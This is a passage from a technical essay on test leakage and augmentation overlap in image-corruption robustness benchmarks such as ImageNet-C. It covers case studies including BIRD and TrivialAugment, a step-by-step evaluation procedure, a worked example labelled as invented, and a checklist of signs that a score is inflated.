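To choose their noise level, Rusak and colleagues took nine candidate strengths, modelled on the noise in ImageNet-C, compared the resulting networks on that benchmark and carried the best ones forward. They looked at the scores both with and without the noise corruptions, so leaving those corruptions out afterwards removes the overlap between training and test noise but not the leakage from tuning on the benchmark.

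In a smaller example from the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues changed the style-transfer weights for Stylized ImageNet to 0.5 for content and 0.5 for style because this lowered the mCE by 0.6 points. Stylized ImageNet was a baseline for AugMix, so the change slightly reduced AugMix's lead over it. But the change also helped the combination of the two methods, which gave their best result.

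An advantage of 0.6 points is small next to AugMix's gain of 12.2, but it can determine which of two close methods scores higher. Methods with many settings also have more chances to gain such an advantage.

Holding back some images for tuning doesn't solve the problem if they are corrupted in the same ways as the test images. Siedel and colleagues tuned their stylization recipe partly by its robustness on held-back images, but they don't name the corruptions they used to measure it. If they used the test's corruptions, the recipe was tuned on the same types of damage it was later tested on, even though the images were different.

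### Why the four validation corruptions are a weak safeguard

Tuning on ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions is better than tuning on the test itself, but each of them resembles at least one test corruption.

Speckle noise clearly resembles shot noise, since both add more noise to brighter pixels. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, looks much like defocus blur. Spatter and saturate are looser matches. Spatter covers parts of the picture, as snow and frost do, and saturate changes the colours of the whole picture, somewhat as brightness and contrast change the light.

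Rusak and colleagues' results show how much the resemblance can matter. When they trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, compared with 45.2% for Stylized ImageNet and 48.3% for AugMix. A setting that does well on speckle noise will probably also do well on three of the test corruptions.

When Kireev and colleagues repeated their tuning on the four validation corruptions, their results hardly changed. This common reassurance is hard to interpret, because there may have been little leakage to begin with, or the two sets of corruptions may be so alike that they favour the same settings.

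### A case to judge: BIRD

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, followed the official split closely, yet their result leaves open whether the robustness extends to unlike corruptions. Their method passes robustness from one network, the teacher, to another, the student. The teacher trains on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied to a simple dataset such as CIFAR-10. The student learns a harder dataset, such as CIFAR-100, from clean pictures only. It minimises

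α·L_task + (1 − α)·(1 − CKA)

L_task is the student's ordinary loss, and α sets the balance between the two terms. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether images with similar representations in a teacher layer also have similar representations in a student layer. Pogoncheff and Beyeler then tested the students on the four validation corruptions.

With CIFAR-10 teachers and CIFAR-100 students, accuracy on clean and corrupted images combined rose by an average of 4.5 points across three types of network, but clean accuracy fell by about 2.4 points. The students closed 32.6% of the gap between an ordinary student and one trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method.

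Much of what Pogoncheff and Beyeler do is good practice. They clearly state which corruptions the teacher saw, and they report clean accuracy, every run and the results for each corruption and severity. The rival transfer methods also used networks trained on the 15 corruptions, so overlap between those 15 and the four is unlikely to explain BIRD's lead over these methods.

The overlap matters more for the comparison with ordinary students, which had no such teacher. A teacher that has learned to handle shot noise and defocus blur can probably also handle speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The experiment therefore shows that robustness can transfer from one dataset to another, but gives only weak evidence that robustness extends to dissimilar corruptions.

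Tuning may have slightly improved the reported results. Pogoncheff and Beyeler chose the layers by measuring how useful each layer's features remained on images with ImageNet-C corruptions, but they don't specify which corruptions. They also report the best result from a range of settings for each method. The choice of layer probably had little effect, since nearby layers worked almost as well.

The abstract claims an improvement in robust accuracy of "up to 16%" over the strongest baseline, but the largest lead in the main results is 2.8 percentage points. The 16% seems to be the difference between the shares of the gap recovered, 32.6% and 16.2%.

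A stricter test would need few changes, because Pogoncheff and Beyeler already trained 144 teachers on varying corruptions for another experiment. If some of those teachers were trained without blur, testing their students on blur would show whether robustness extends to a new family of corruptions.

### Does TrivialAugment overlap with the test?

Müller and Hutter's *TrivialAugment* (2021) introduced a "tuning-free" method, which leaves little room for leakage through tuning. Overlap with the test corruptions is a bigger concern. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* lists TrivialAugment's 14 options, two of which, brightness and contrast, are also corruptions in ImageNet-C. The method chooses among the 14 at random, so about one training picture in seven has altered brightness or contrast. That is easily enough for a network to learn from,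 given Mintun and colleagues' finding that rare examples suffice.

Other options overlap less directly. The colour operation resembles saturate, one of the validation corruptions, and reducing sharpness can resemble a mild blur. Posterize and solarize can overlap with test corruptions here, as they can in AugMix. Shifts are less of a concern because TrivialAugment doesn't blend the shifted copies.

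The overlap doesn't seem to explain TrivialAugment's success in general. In Siedel and colleagues' results, its lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.5 points on the standard corruptions to 1.8 on the dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100 the lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, and on TinyImageNet it stayed at about 3.5. But on full-size ImageNet images, TrivialAugment beat AugMix on the standard test and lost to it on ImageNet-C-bar.

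Researchers who want a fair score on the standard test should remove the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with AutoAugment, and report that score alongside the full method's. They should keep all four operations if they only want a good classifier.

### A procedure for choosing and testing

These steps guard against both overlap and leakage through tuning:

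1. List every operation in the augmentation, and in the recipe behind any pretrained weights.
2. Sort the corruption types into families, and assign each whole family to training, validation or testing.
3. Decide how to choose between settings before seeing any results, for example by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy on the validation group.
4. Choose the settings on the validation group, using pictures held back from the training set.
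5. Train every method, including the ordinary baseline, for the same number of passes and from the same starting weights.
6. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
7. Run the test group once. Report clean accuracy, the result for every corruption, the mean and the spread between runs.

Pretrained weights can introduce unnoticed overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions. According to Siedel and colleagues, the best image classifiers supplied with PyTorch were trained with TrivialAugment. A team that fine-tunes one of them may therefore start with a network already trained on images with altered brightness and contrast.

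The split by family follows Mintun and colleagues' proposal to validate and test on dissimilar corruptions. The benchmark's four family names are only a rough guide to similarity, since Laugros and colleagues found that noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap considerably. A convenient alternative is to tune on ImageNet-C and test on ImageNet-C-bar. The report should then label the ImageNet-C figure as a validation score. If the augmentation adds noise, blue sample noise should also be excluded from the final average.

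Training length can change a comparison even when both methods get the same number of passes. Siedel and colleagues' recipe with noise and random erasing matched NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C after both had trained for 300 passes over CIFAR-10, and led by 0.7 points after 600. The comparison would have been misleading if only one method had trained for longer.

Repeated runs matter most on small or difficult datasets. TrivialAugment's accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet images had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over five runs, compared with 0.1 on CIFAR-10. At that spread on TinyImageNet, the best of three runs would on average be about 1.1 points above the mean. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs, so their scores are somewhat inflated compared with other teams' averages.

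The report should also state how many corruptions the average includes and whether the team corrupted the images in memory or read the saved JPEG files. Rusak and colleagues, who used the files, note that Ford and colleagues found lower performance on them than on images corrupted in memory. Mintun and colleagues warn that this choice can especially affect corruptions of fine detail.

### A worked example

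The numbers in this example are invented. A team needs a classifier for wildlife cameras and doesn't know which image corruptions to expect. It compares Method A, which adds random noise to half of the training pictures, with Method B, which blends shifted and recoloured copies of each picture.

The team assigns pixelation and JPEG compression to the validation group and tries three strengths of each method. Method A scores 51%, 54% and 52% on that group, so the team keeps the middle strength. It chooses Method B's strength the same way. It then trains a network with each method, and an ordinary network, from the same weights for 90 passes, three times each.

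The test group has three noise corruptions, three weather corruptions and three that cover part of the image. The table gives the average accuracy for each of these three families, though a full report would list the accuracy on each of the nine corruptions.

| Test pictures (invented results) | Ordinary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Noise | 30.0% | 60.0% | 42.0% |
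| Weather | 45.0% | 47.0% | 52.0% |
| Partly covered | 48.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Mean of all nine corruptions | 41.0% | 51.3% | 48.0% |
| Mean without noise | 46.5% | 47.0% | 51.0% |

Method A leads Method B by 3.3 points across all nine corruptions. But Method A's training included noise, and the noise corruptions account for 10.0 of the 10.3 points it gained over the ordinary network. Without them, Method B leads by 4.0 points. The standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

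The team must check Method B in the same way. Some of its recoloured pictures look foggy, so the team retrains it without the operation that causes this. Its accuracy on weather falls from 52% to 51%, and its mean accuracy excluding noise falls from 51.0% to 50.5%. It still beats Method A, so the team chooses Method B and reports both versions.

The choice would change if the team learned that noise was common. Suppose noise affects a share p of the corrupted pictures, and the other corruptions occur in the same relative proportions as in the test. Method A's expected accuracy is then 60p + 47(1 − p), and Method B's is 42p + 51(1 − p), so Method A is better when p is above about 18%. Noise could easily exceed that share if many of the photographs come from night-time cameras. The team would then be in the first case, with a known corruption, and should say that it trained on noise.

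Published results contain similar reversals. Siedel and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network with noise and random erasing, and another with Mixup and CutMix, two methods that mix different pictures. The first network did better on the standard corruptions (62.4% to 53.0%) but worse on the dissimilar ones (55.9% to 58.1%). This reversal occurred even though they had followed the rule and left out the types of noise that occur in the test.

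### Signs of leakage

Some of these checks need only the published results, while others require retraining. None of the signs proves that a score is inflated.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| One family provides most of the gain | Recalculate the mean without that family |
| An operation shares a name or a look with a test corruption | Retrain without it, and compare clean and corrupted accuracy |
| The researchers chose settings by the test score, or don't explain their choice | Choose the settings again on a different family, then retest |
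| The validation corruptions resemble the test corruptions | Test on a family absent from both training and tuning |
| The gain is much smaller on ImageNet-C-bar | Calculate the share of the gain kept |
| The new method trained for longer or started from different weights | Retrain the baseline with the same schedule and weights |
| The report gives only the best run | Repeat the runs and compare the averages |
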